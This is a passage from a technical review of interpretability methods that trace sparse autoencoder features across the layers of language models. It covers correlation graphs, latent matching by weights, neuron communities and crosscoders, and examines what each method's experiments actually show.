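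Many of the communities were simple chains with one latent per layer. In others, a general latent was followed by more specialised ones. For instance, a latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Some communities were mistakes, such as one that combined the names "Allen" and "Adams".

Modularity treats all pairs of latents as possible links, although this graph only has links between adjacent layers. Suppose a chain of 12 latents has 11 links of strength 1. Cutting it in half breaks one link. The link strengths of the latents in each half sum to 11, so the expected strength between the halves is 11 × 11/2m, where m is the total link strength in the graph. If the chain is the whole graph, m is 11 and the expected strength is 5.5, which is more than the actual strength of 1, so cutting the chain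 increases modularity. If the graph contains a hundred such chains, the expected strength is only 0.055, and the chain stays whole. The apparent lifespan of a feature can therefore depend on what else is in the graph. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that Louvain cut up modules in this way in networks made of MLP layers. Few of the modules it found spanned the full depth, although the real ones visibly did.

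### What ablating a latent can show

None of these scores measures influence, so Balcells and colleagues also ran the ablations described earlier, in which correlation was a weak indicator of causal effect. For each score, they tested 1,100 of the 6.6 billion pairs.

Single ablations can miss a redundant cause, but they can also show a large causal effect for a feature that the model merely carries forward. An SAE latent for the residual stream stands for a direction in the stream, not a component that sends a signal to the next layer. Setting the latent to zero removes that direction from the vector. If the next layer leaves the direction unchanged, the feature is missing from that layer's output too, and the matching latent there does not activate. Persistence alone could therefore produce the trend that the researchers found.

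A more informative experiment would remove the direction from the inputs to the next layer's attention and MLP blocks but leave it in the residual stream. Any change in the later latent would then come from that layer's computation.

### Components from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues needed far less data for *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran one short prompt at a time through Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model with published SAEs of 16,384 latents per layer. In a typical prompt, they gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asked for China's.

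At each layer they selected every latent that was among the five most active on at least one token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. They then removed latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, since these tend to be too general to interpret. Each group of remaining latents connected directly or through other latents formed a component.

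To test the components, the researchers zeroed the latents of the component that matched the prompt and amplified those of another. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model answered "English". They changed the concept (the country or word), the relation (such as capital or currency), or both. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the new component.

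| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The 23% success rate for verb relations is an average of very different results. Steering to "first letter" worked 81% of the time and steering to "capitalise" 31%, but steering to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle such relations better than a group of latents can.

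One objection to these links is that they were computed on a prompt of only about thirty tokens. If two latents are each active only on the token "China", their activations are proportional and their correlation is exactly 1, whatever the latents represent. The links therefore mostly reflect which latents were active at the same position. A China feature that the residual stream carries through all the layers would produce such a component. The example countries in the prompt help a little, because a latent active equally on all four country names correlates at only about 0.5 with one active on "China" alone, so the two stay separate.

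The researchers compared their components with the single most influential latent in each. In the country task, that latent alone achieved 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, lower than the full components. They conclude that groups of latents represent these concepts. But a component lets them intervene at many layers, while a single latent lets them intervene at only one. Steering the same persistent feature at every layer would probably also work better than steering it at one layer. A fairer comparison would use one latent per layer, all with the same meaning.

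The depth of the components is better evidence that they are not all copies of the input. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as expected if the residual stream carries information from the word's embedding. Components for relations in the country and translation tasks mostly lie in the last quarter to half of the model, so the model must have computed or retrieved something in earlier layers. These features may also persist across layers once they appear.

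The ablations show that the components affect the model's answers, and that their effects are fairly specific. Removing the country components left accuracy at 93% for translation and 100% for verbs. The verb components were less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%. The ablations do not test the links between latents, however. The researchers changed all the latents in a component together and looked at the final answer, so a component of unconnected latents that each make "Beijing" more likely would also pass this test.

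Some of the success also comes from selecting components by hand. Co-activation produced the candidates, but only two or three per prompt had a marked effect on the output. For the country task, the researchers chose among these by ablating each one and seeing how the answers changed. For the other tasks, they merged several.

### Matching latents by their weights

Matching does not require any text at all. In SAE Match, the method that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, each latent in one layer gets exactly one partner in another. The method chooses the pairing π that makes the total squared distance between decoder vectors as small as possible:

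Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′π(i)‖²

where d and d′ are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs. The two layers must have the same number of latents, and a standard algorithm for assignment problems finds the pairing.

The researchers also allow for differences in scale. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. They multiply each latent's decoder vector by its θ and divide its encoder weights by θ, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The length of the new decoder vector is the size of the smallest contribution the latent makes when active. Suppose a latent with decoder vector (1, 0) and θ = 2 has two possible partners: one with the same decoder vector and θ = 6, and one with decoder vector (0.96, 0.28) and θ = 2. Before the adjustment, the first partner is closer, at a distance of zero. After it, the squared distances are 16 and 0.32, so the method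 chooses the second.

A language model compared descriptions of the matched latents in Gemma 2 2B and found almost none with the same meaning before layer 10. After that the matches improved, and similarity remained significant for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to differences in how sparse the SAEs are. The SAE at layer 2 has an L0 of 141, and the one at layer 3 has an L0 of 59. When latents are matched one to one, at least 82 of the 141 layer 2 latents active on an average token must have an inactive partner, even if the model changes nothing between the layers. When they picked SAEs with similar L0 values, the matched latents gave a better estimate of the next layer's activations. This is direct evidence that a missing match can reflect a choice made in training the SAEs.

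They also skipped a layer and used the matched latents to estimate its output. From layer 10 on, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but using the previous layer's reconstruction unchanged worked at least as well in their comparison. The experiment therefore supports persistence across layers more than it shows what the skipped layer adds.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, try to distinguish features carried over from the previous layer from new ones. They compare each latent's decoder vector with those of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. A feature was probably carried over if its only close match is in the residual stream, and is probably new if it has a close match only in the attention or MLP output. Several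 latents can share a match, so the method doesn't force every latent into a pair.

Laptev and colleagues matched latents by closest decoder vector, then checked whether the matched latents were active at the same time. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer new features came from MLP blocks after layer 18, and more came from the previous layer's stream. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, turnover was highest in the late layers, but that analysis matched features by a correlation of 0.95, which requires nearly identical activations. Because both the models and the criteria differ, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

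Matching latents by their weights becomes less reliable as the layers get farther apart. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Decoder vectors five or six layers apart had almost no similarity, yet between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had at least one partner with which they co-activated far more often than chance. Matching by weights would have missed these links. However, the criterion for a link was a pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected co-activations) above 3, which rare latents can easily meet by chance. If two latents are each active on 50 of the sample's 500,000 positions, the expected number of co-activations is 0.005, so a single co-activation gives a ratio of 200 and a natural logarithm of 5.3. Unless a minimum count excludes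 such pairs, many of the links could be accidental.

A third approach combines activations with geometry. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes a latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation. To compare latents from two layers, the method takes the model's vectors for both sets of tokens at one of the layers and calculates how far one set would have to move to become the other. Two latents that respond to "Estonia" in different sentences can then be close even though they share no token in the sample. The paper reports better matches than with decoder vectors, both between neighbouring layers and across many layers, though a feature that persists across layers will still match itself.

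### Clusters across the whole model

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu et al., 2026) looks for much larger groups. It sorts the SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B into 270 clusters, an approach borrowed from brain atlases, which divide the cortex into regions by function.

The data are the model's activations on answers from many benchmarks, averaged over each sentence. After filtering out latents that are rarely active or respond too broadly, the researchers cluster the rest by how similarly they respond across sentences. The cost of putting a latent into a cluster is

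1 − cosine similarity + 0.01 × average distance in layers

so a cluster whose members are ten layers away on average costs an extra 0.1. They tried from 10 to 300 clusters. The number 270 scored best on a mixture of clustering quality and two ratings, partly by a language model, of how specific and how redundant the descriptions of the clusters were.

Averaging activations over each sentence makes two latents look co-active if they are active in the same sentences, even if they are never active on the same token.

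Sun and colleagues compute the strength of links between clusters from decoder and encoder vectors, not from correlations. They pair each latent in one cluster with every latent at a later layer in another, take the cosine similarity between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector, and average over all pairs. This measures how well later latents could read what earlier ones write, but it does not correct for persistence. If the residual stream carries a feature unchanged, the later encoder reads the same direction that the earlier decoder wrote, and the similarity is high even though no layer has computed anything new. The clustering also tends to group copies of a persistent feature together, because they respond to the same sentences.

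Averaging can also hide real connections. If 5,000 pairs run forward between two clusters and only one has a similarity of 0.5, that pair contributes 0.0001 to the average.

The researchers also intervened on whole clusters. Suppressing clusters linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated clusters. As with the components from single prompts, this result supports the groups but does not test the connections between them.

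### Graphs of neurons

Measuring correlations does not require SAEs either. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, computed the Pearson correlations between all coordinates of a layer's output while a model read a passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They then trained a simple predictor to estimate from these correlations how well the model predicted the passage. For GPT-2, a linear predictor explained 85% of the variance in performance, compared with 40% for one that used the activations. With only 1% of the correlations, the predictors explained over 60%. So co-activation contains information that is hard to extract from activations alone. But each set of correlations covers a single layer, and correlations can predict performance without reflecting causal links.

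Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, covered all layers without computing a table of pairwise correlations. They collected the outputs of every MLP block and applied independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging that treats the signals as mixtures of a few independent sources. The units that contribute most to one source form a network. In GPT-2, masking ten such networks, less than 2% of the units, lowered accuracy on a sentiment task from 92% to 54%, while masking a random 15% of units left it at 91%. Random units are a weak control because the method may select units with unusually large activations. A fairer test would mask other units with similarly large activations.

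*FNF* (2026) applies the same analysis to the output of whole transformer blocks to recognise which models belong to the same family. That output includes everything the residual stream has carried forward. This doesn't interfere with identifying a model, but it makes the networks harder to interpret as groups that work together.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) built the largest graph of neurons across layers in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used 10 million prompts and the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which contain about 430,000 neurons and 92 billion possible pairs. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they selected only five neurons per layer for each prompt and counted how often two neurons were selected together. They based the selection on each neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's top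 prediction, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that neuron, rather than on activation alone.

Some neurons are selected so often that they co-occur with everything. The researchers therefore measured how many standard deviations each pair's count lay above chance, and kept pairs that were at least 8 above and co-occurred at least five times. If two neurons each appear in 10,000 of the 10 million prompts, they would co-occur 10 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the pair needs at least 36 co-occurrences to be kept. The researchers then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph at six levels of detail.

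One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed most predictions substantially. Most predictions stayed almost intact when those layers kept only these six neurons, plus four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and the other 86,006 were removed. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because they can partly replace one another, so testing one neuron at a time would have missed the group.

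Communities that passed tests of this kind accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller run with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues compared ways of selecting the neurons. Selecting them by activations and gradients together produced communities that covered 9.9% of prompts. Selecting them by activation alone reduced coverage to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the 2.9% from shuffling neurons between the original communities.

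The shuffled communities are a demanding baseline because they still consist of neurons identified as important using gradients. The run also used neurons instead of SAE latents, and neurons have many meanings, which makes their co-activation harder to interpret. Even so, the run is the most direct comparison of co-activation with and without information about influence, and co-activation alone found few groups that controlled the model's predictions.

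## The case for learning one dictionary for all layers

Methods based on correlation start with separate units for each layer and then match them across layers. A crosscoder doesn't need the matching step, because one latent can represent the same feature at several layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in October 2024, in a note they described as preliminary.

### How a crosscoder works

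An SAE reads one activation vector and rebuilds it. A crosscoder reads the vectors x₁, x₂, …, x_L that one token has at L different layers. Each layer has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs and applies a ReLU, which gives one list f of latent activations for the token:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + c)

Each layer also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's vector from the shared list. If dᵢₗ is the decoder vector of latent i at layer l, then

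x̂ₗ = bₗ + f₁d₁ₗ + f₂d₂ₗ + …

loss = Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ_L‖)

The decoder vectors of an SAE usually have a fixed length. In a crosscoder, the lengths have to vary because they indicate how strongly a feature is present at each layer, so the sparsity penalty includes the decoder norms.

Suppose a model represents place names along (1, 0) at one layer and along (0, 1) at the next. A crosscoder latent can have encoder weights (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) at the two layers, and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a token with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) at these layers, the latent's activation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and both reconstructions are exact. Matching two SAEs by their decoder vectors would miss this feature, because the two directions are at right angles.

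But the latent has only one activation per token. If the model recognises a place name only at the later layer, the vectors are (0, 0) and (0, 2). The activation is then 1, and the reconstructions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are both wrong.

### Two reasons to merge layers

One reason to learn a shared dictionary is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one feature. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Lindsey and colleagues describe neighbouring layers as almost parallel branches, except that the earlier one can influence the later one. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split a single step between two layers. A dictionary for either layer's output would then contain only part of the feature. When a network's branches are fully parallel, researchers can learn one dictionary for all of them, and the crosscoder applies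 the same idea to layers.

The other reason is that features persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with five successive layers. Features 1 and 2 are present at all five. The MLP blocks at the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is also present at the fifth. Separate SAEs need 13 latents, two at each of the five layers and a third at each of the last three. A diagram of how these latents influence one another needs ten arrows for features that persist from one layer to the next, and four more for the two stages that compute feature 3. An ideal crosscoder has three latents, connected by two arrows.

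Learning one dictionary for all layers could make it much easier to trace causes. Suppose a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature that the model computed at layer 1. With separate SAEs, a researcher has to follow the feature through a chain of nearly identical latents. With a crosscoder whose latents each read from a single layer, the researcher can trace it directly to layer 1. However, this shorter path exists only in the crosscoder's description of the model. The model still carries the feature through all the layers in between, and any of them could change it.

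### Grouping latents during training

Lindsey and colleagues doubt that clustering the latents of separate SAEs would work as well as training a crosscoder, because SAE training is partly random. One SAE may split a feature that another keeps whole, as in the Estonia example above, and then no clustering algorithm can match the latents one to one. This mismatch can't arise in a crosscoder because both layers share the same latents.

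This advantage applies only within a single crosscoder. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from different random starting values, while rare ones vary a lot. Crosscoder training also starts from random values, so two crosscoders may well split the Estonia feature differently, even though each splits it the same way at every layer. Clustering can at least show that two SAEs divide features differently, but researchers can't tell from a single crosscoder whether another run would have divided them differently.

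Crosscoders also keep the basic assumption behind clustering, that co-activation defines a feature's identity. Lindsey and colleagues write that a crosscoder treats features at different layers as the same if they activate on the same data points. Researchers who measure correlations can look at two latents with a correlation of 0.8 and decide whether to treat them as one feature, but in a crosscoder the training loss determines this.

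### Without sparsity, a crosscoder summarises the covariance matrix

The link to correlation is exact if we remove the ReLU and the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder is then a linear autoencoder. It joins a token's vectors from all L layers into one long vector, compresses this vector into m numbers, and rebuilds it with as little squared error as possible. The best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions in which the data vary most. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the joined vector's covariance matrix, which contains the covariances within each layer and every cross-layer covariance table.

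Take one unit a from an early layer and one unit b from a later layer, each with variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.8:

C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The variance along the shared direction (1, 1)/√2 is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and along the opposing direction (1, −1)/√2 it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The total is 2, so a single latent for the shared direction captures 1.8/2 = 90% of the variance. It reconstructs each unit as their average, (a + b)/2.

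At least two arrangements produce this matrix:

- a and b both read a feature with variance 0.8 from the stream, and each adds its own noise with variance 0.2
- a influences b, with b = 0.8a plus noise of variance 0.36

The linear crosscoder learns the same latent in both cases. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two arrangements produce identical data. No method that uses only recorded activations can then tell them apart, however it enforces sparsity, but ablating a could.

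The remaining 10% of the variance is the difference between a and b, which includes anything new that happened between the two layers. With few latents, a linear crosscoder therefore describes what persists across layers and drops what changes. This effect grows with the number of layers. If units at 18 layers all correlate with one another at 0.8, one latent captures (1 + 17 × 0.8)/18 = 81% of their total variance, and the other 17 directions share the remaining 19%.

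### What sparsity changes

A linear autoencoder doesn't determine individual latents, because any invertible mixing of them gives the same reconstruction if the decoder undoes it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) explains that such an autoencoder learns the subspace spanned by the leading directions, but not the directions themselves. It also learns nothing useful once it has as many latents as input dimensions, because it can then copy the input. Twelve layers of width 768 have 9,216 dimensions together, so a linear crosscoder with 24,576 latents could reconstruct them perfectly.

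Sparsity removes most of this freedom, because mixing the latents makes more of them active at once. Suppose 1% of tokens contain a feature that persists across two layers, with activations (1, 1), and another 1% contain a feature that only the later layer computes, with activations (0, 1). The leading principal direction is about (0.53, 0.85), which blends the two features, and PCA needs both principal directions to reconstruct the activations on either kind of token. A sparse crosscoder can learn one latent with decoder weights (1, 1) and another with (0, 1), so it needs only one latent for each of these tokens.

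Nonlinear training can also pick up structure that a covariance matrix doesn't contain. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that does not show up in the covariances. A linear autoencoder recovers this direction no better than chance, while nonlinear ones can learn it. A crosscoder can therefore separate features that a table of correlations blends together. But sparsity only reflects which latents are active together on few tokens, and a feature that persists across layers can look the same in that respect as one that always triggers another.

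### What it costs to span several layers

The form of the sparsity penalty strongly affects whether latents span several layers. Suppose a latent has decoder norm 1 at each of N layers and norm 0 elsewhere. The loss above sums the norms, so the penalty is N per unit of activation. Concatenating the decoder vectors and taking the norm of the result would instead give a penalty of √(1 + 1 + … + 1) = √N. For N = 18, the two penalties are 18 and about 4.2.

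| One feature, present at N layers | Summed norms | Joined norm |
|---|---|---|
| N latents, one per layer | N | N |
| One shared latent | N | √N |

With summed norms, the penalty is the same whether one latent represents the feature or N separate latents do. In the example with the activations (1, 1) and (0, 1), the decoder weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) achieve the same loss as (1, 1) and (0, 1), with the same number of latents. However, they represent the persistent feature as two unrelated ones. The incentive to merge must come mainly from the limited size of the dictionary, since merging frees latents for other features.

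Lindsey and colleagues used summed norms in all their experiments, although they acknowledge that the joined norm gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model. Summing the norms makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to one layer.

Researchers have found a drawback of the summed penalty by using crosscoders to compare two models. They often train a crosscoder on the same layer of a base model and its chat version to find out what chat training changed. Dumas, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the summed penalty can make a concept look unique to the chat model when both models have it. The same problem could occur between layers, making one persistent feature look like several local ones.

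Later work often replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses it because the older penalty can shrink activations and decouple latents that belong together. Because BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, it favors one shared latent over two separate ones.

The choice between joined and summed norms may matter less in other designs. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs, normally use the joined norm. In an online comment, Hansen reports that switching to summed norms while training them for Qwen 3 had little effect on how unevenly the active latents were spread over the layers, but widened the range of decoder norms and made the penalty harder to tune.

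### Weights instead of pairs

A crosscoder for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and a stream 768 wide, has

2 × 12 × 768 × 24,576 ≈ 453 million

encoder and decoder weights. A table of all pairs between the latents of 12 separate SAEs had 43.5 billion entries, about 96 times as many. The number of crosscoder weights also grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

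The comparison makes the crosscoder look somewhat better than it is, because its 24,576 latents replace the 294,912 in the 12 SAEs. As Demou and colleagues point out, it still has as many weights as the 12 SAEs combined. If someone has already published the SAEs, measuring correlations requires no further training, whereas a crosscoder must be trained from scratch. Demou and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-2 small with 300 million tokens, while Balcells and colleagues measured correlations on 10 million.

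The crosscoder has fewer weights than there are pairs of SAE latents, but it is still larger than the raw covariance matrix of the stream dimensions. The joined vector has 9,216 dimensions and therefore about 42 million pairs, less than a tenth of the number of weights in the crosscoder. The crosscoder needs its extra weights to find individual features, which the covariance matrix doesn't separate.

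### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They trained crosscoders that read and reconstructed every layer, and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. They scaled each layer's activations separately so that all layers contributed about equally to the loss. For each compute budget, they searched for the best number of latents.

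With the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But they were less efficient to train, because every latent needs weights at all 18 layers. At large compute budgets, they needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The advantage was much larger when the researchers compared reconstruction error with the number of latents active anywhere in the model. That count strongly favours crosscoders by construction, because ten features that persist through the whole model add 180 active latents to the SAEs' total and only 10 to a crosscoder's. The count is the right measure for anyone who wants a short description of the whole model, but it doesn't show that the merged latents are better units.

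Lindsey and colleagues infer from the lower loss that the layers contain a lot of redundant, linearly correlated structure. But Gahtan and colleagues found high similarity between layers even in untrained models, so a crosscoder would probably also need fewer latents than separate SAEs in an untrained network. Training a crosscoder on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from addition in the residual stream alone.

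Results from Demou and colleagues are probably compatible with this experiment, even though their ordinary crosscoders rebuilt activations worse than SAEs in all four models they tested. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the crosscoder and 1.58 for the SAEs. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents for eight layers together. If each SAE had the same number, as the matched training settings suggest, the SAEs had eight times as many in total. A crosscoder could rebuild activations better than SAEs with the same total number of latents, but worse than SAEs with eight times as many.

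### Features that drift

The decoder norms in the 18-layer model show how strong a latent is at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues plotted them for 50 random latents. Most latents peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many had substantial norms at most or all layers. Gradual growth would be expected if several layers build a feature together, but also if one layer computes the feature and the next amplifies it. The researchers say they can't distinguish these cases without analysing the circuits.

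The decoder directions also drifted substantially across layers, even where the norm stayed high, though they were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict. Some latents had large norms throughout the model while their directions changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that residual connections do not simply relay these features.

But a latent's decoder vector can also drift because the latent comes to include a second feature, even if the first hasn't moved. Suppose the stream carries a city feature unchanged along direction u, and a later layer always adds the city's country along v, which is perpendicular to u and equally strong. One latent can represent both. Its decoder vector is u before that layer and u + v afterwards, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.71.

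A second experiment gives more direct evidence that features can change direction. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose latents read the residual stream before an MLP block and rebuild both that stream and the block's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the block, only in its output, and in both. The two decoder directions of each shared latent were positively but weakly correlated. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features largely unchanged but along a different direction. Latents found only in the output often combined more specific ones. For example, a latent for words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", received its strongest inputs from latents for the individual words.

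### Restricting what a latent can read

A latent that reads every layer makes causes harder to study, because its activation may depend on layer 15 while it helps to explain layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues call crosscoders with such latents acausal. In their weakly causal version, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. They also tried limiting each latent to a window of K neighbouring layers.

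| Design | A latent reads | A latent rebuilds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | one layer | the same layer | least computation for a given loss, most latents |
| Window of K layers | K layers | the same K layers | loss changes steadily with K |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones | 3 to 4 times as many latents as acausal |
| Acausal | all layers | all layers | fewest latents, most computation |

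The loss changed almost linearly as the crosscoder's window widened from one layer to all of them, with no obvious best size. This fits the gradual decline of the decoder norms, since there is no typical distance at which features end. The researchers had hoped that a moderate window would provide most of the benefit with less computation, but a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same amount of computation.

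Weakly causal crosscoders need more latents than acausal ones, but each latent has fewer weights. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at each layer, or 36 vectors in total. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector and, if the latents are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, or 10.5 vectors in total. An acausal latent therefore has about 3.4 times as many weights, which roughly offsets the larger number of weakly causal latents. In measurements, weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly less computation than acausal ones to reach the same loss, and slightly more than SAEs. Software that skips inactive latents might reduce their computation below that of SAEs, because most of their weights are in the decoder.

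They do bring back quadratic growth with depth if every layer has its own full dictionary. With 24,576 latents at each of GPT-2's 12 layers, there are 12 sets of encoder vectors and 12 × 13/2 = 78 sets of decoder vectors, or 1.7 billion weights. That is still far fewer than 43.5 billion pairs, but doubling the depth would nearly quadruple the number of weights.

### Dictionaries that keep one direction

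Before crosscoders existed, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one sparse dictionary to the vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Each vector was a separate example, and each dictionary entry had the same direction at every layer. A feature therefore counts as the same at two layers if its direction is the same, whereas a crosscoder requires it to be active on the same tokens.

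One entry shows how a representation develops across layers. At the first layer, it responded to the word "left" in any sense. By layer 4, it responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier using only this entry's activation identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another entry, which responded to several adjectives in a row, began to form at layer 4 and was reliable by layer 8.

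Yun and colleagues measured how strong each dictionary entry was at every layer by averaging its 1,000 highest activations there. They found that the curves were smooth and concluded that strong early features are carried to the end of the model and fade gradually.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) also expected features to persist, so that a latent would switch on at some layer and stay on for that token. They studied mostly Pythia models and trained one SAE on the vectors from all layers of each, allowing 32 active latents per vector. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single token a latent tended to be active at only one.

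They measured this by treating a latent's activations as a distribution over layers. That distribution's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. If the standard deviation over all tokens were five layers, the standard deviation on one token would be about 0.5 to 1.6 layers.

This does not contradict the smooth curves from BERT. Yun and colleagues selected the 1,000 highest activations separately at each layer, so the tokens used for one point on a curve may differ from those used for the next. An entry could be active at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 8 on others, and its curve would still be smooth. The curves therefore can't show that a feature persists on any particular token.

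Drift is one explanation for the result on single tokens. If a feature's direction changes with depth, a latent with a fixed direction soon stops matching it and another latent becomes active instead. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a linear transformation for each layer that maps its vectors towards their form at the last layer. Activity on single tokens spread across more layers, but the overall result stayed the same. Competition between latents may also contribute. Only 32 latents can be active for each vector, so the latent for a persistent feature drops out when 32 others become stronger, even if the feature is still in the stream.

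Lawson and colleagues first tried encoding all layers together, as a crosscoder does, but gave up. Because each latent then had only one activation per token for all layers, they could not plot how its activity changes with depth. They also doubted that joint encoding makes sense when attention can change most of the information at a position. For example, the vector for a word may mainly describe the word itself in early layers and its context in later ones.

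As their objection suggests, a crosscoder assumes that a feature always appears at the same depth, because a latent's decoder norms are the same for every token. But a model might represent "Tallinn" as a capital at layer 3 and not link "the city where she was born" to Tallinn until layer 12. A crosscoder would have to use two latents, or one that fits both cases badly. The multi-layer SAE can use one latent for both, provided that the feature's direction stays the same across layers, which a crosscoder doesn't require.

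Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, avoid both assumptions. Each layer has its own latents, which are trained to predict the latents at the next layer. Training starts at the last layer, whose latents must preserve the model's output, and works backwards. In eight language models, this method produced a closer correspondence between latents at neighbouring layers than comparable methods did. Because training encourages this correspondence, the result alone doesn't show that the model itself links the features. The researchers also used ablations to test for causal effects.

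### Crosscoders for open models

Many of the crosscoders trained since 2024 compare models or training checkpoints rather than layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compare copies of a model saved at different points in training to see when features form. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compare a standard model with one that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 latents trained on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and reports that training was quite sensitive for crosscoders over several layers.

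Google DeepMind has released crosscoders over layers for larger open models as part of Gemma Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page dates to December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 64,000 to a million latents. They use only four layers of each model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, which in the largest model are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A latent that reads from layer 31 may represent a feature that appeared at any of the fifteen layers after layer 16, so these crosscoders can track features that persist across many layers but can't locate a change precisely.

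To save computation, McDougall and colleagues initialized the crosscoders with latents from existing SAEs instead of random weights. When they first tried combining these latents, many from different layers represented nearly the same concept. They therefore selected latents from the earliest layer to the latest, and excluded the later-layer latents most similar to each one they selected. They measured similarity by the dot product of the selected latent's decoder vector with the later latents' encoder vectors. They then trained the combined dictionary further.

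The decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values during this training. Part of the grouping in the released crosscoders therefore comes from a pairwise comparison of SAE latents, which joint training was supposed to make unnecessary. Starting this way was meant to save compute and doesn't show that crosscoders need it, but it does suggest that matching latents from separate SAEs works well enough to be useful. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers, and how multi-layer dictionaries could help.

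## The case for tracing influence through weights

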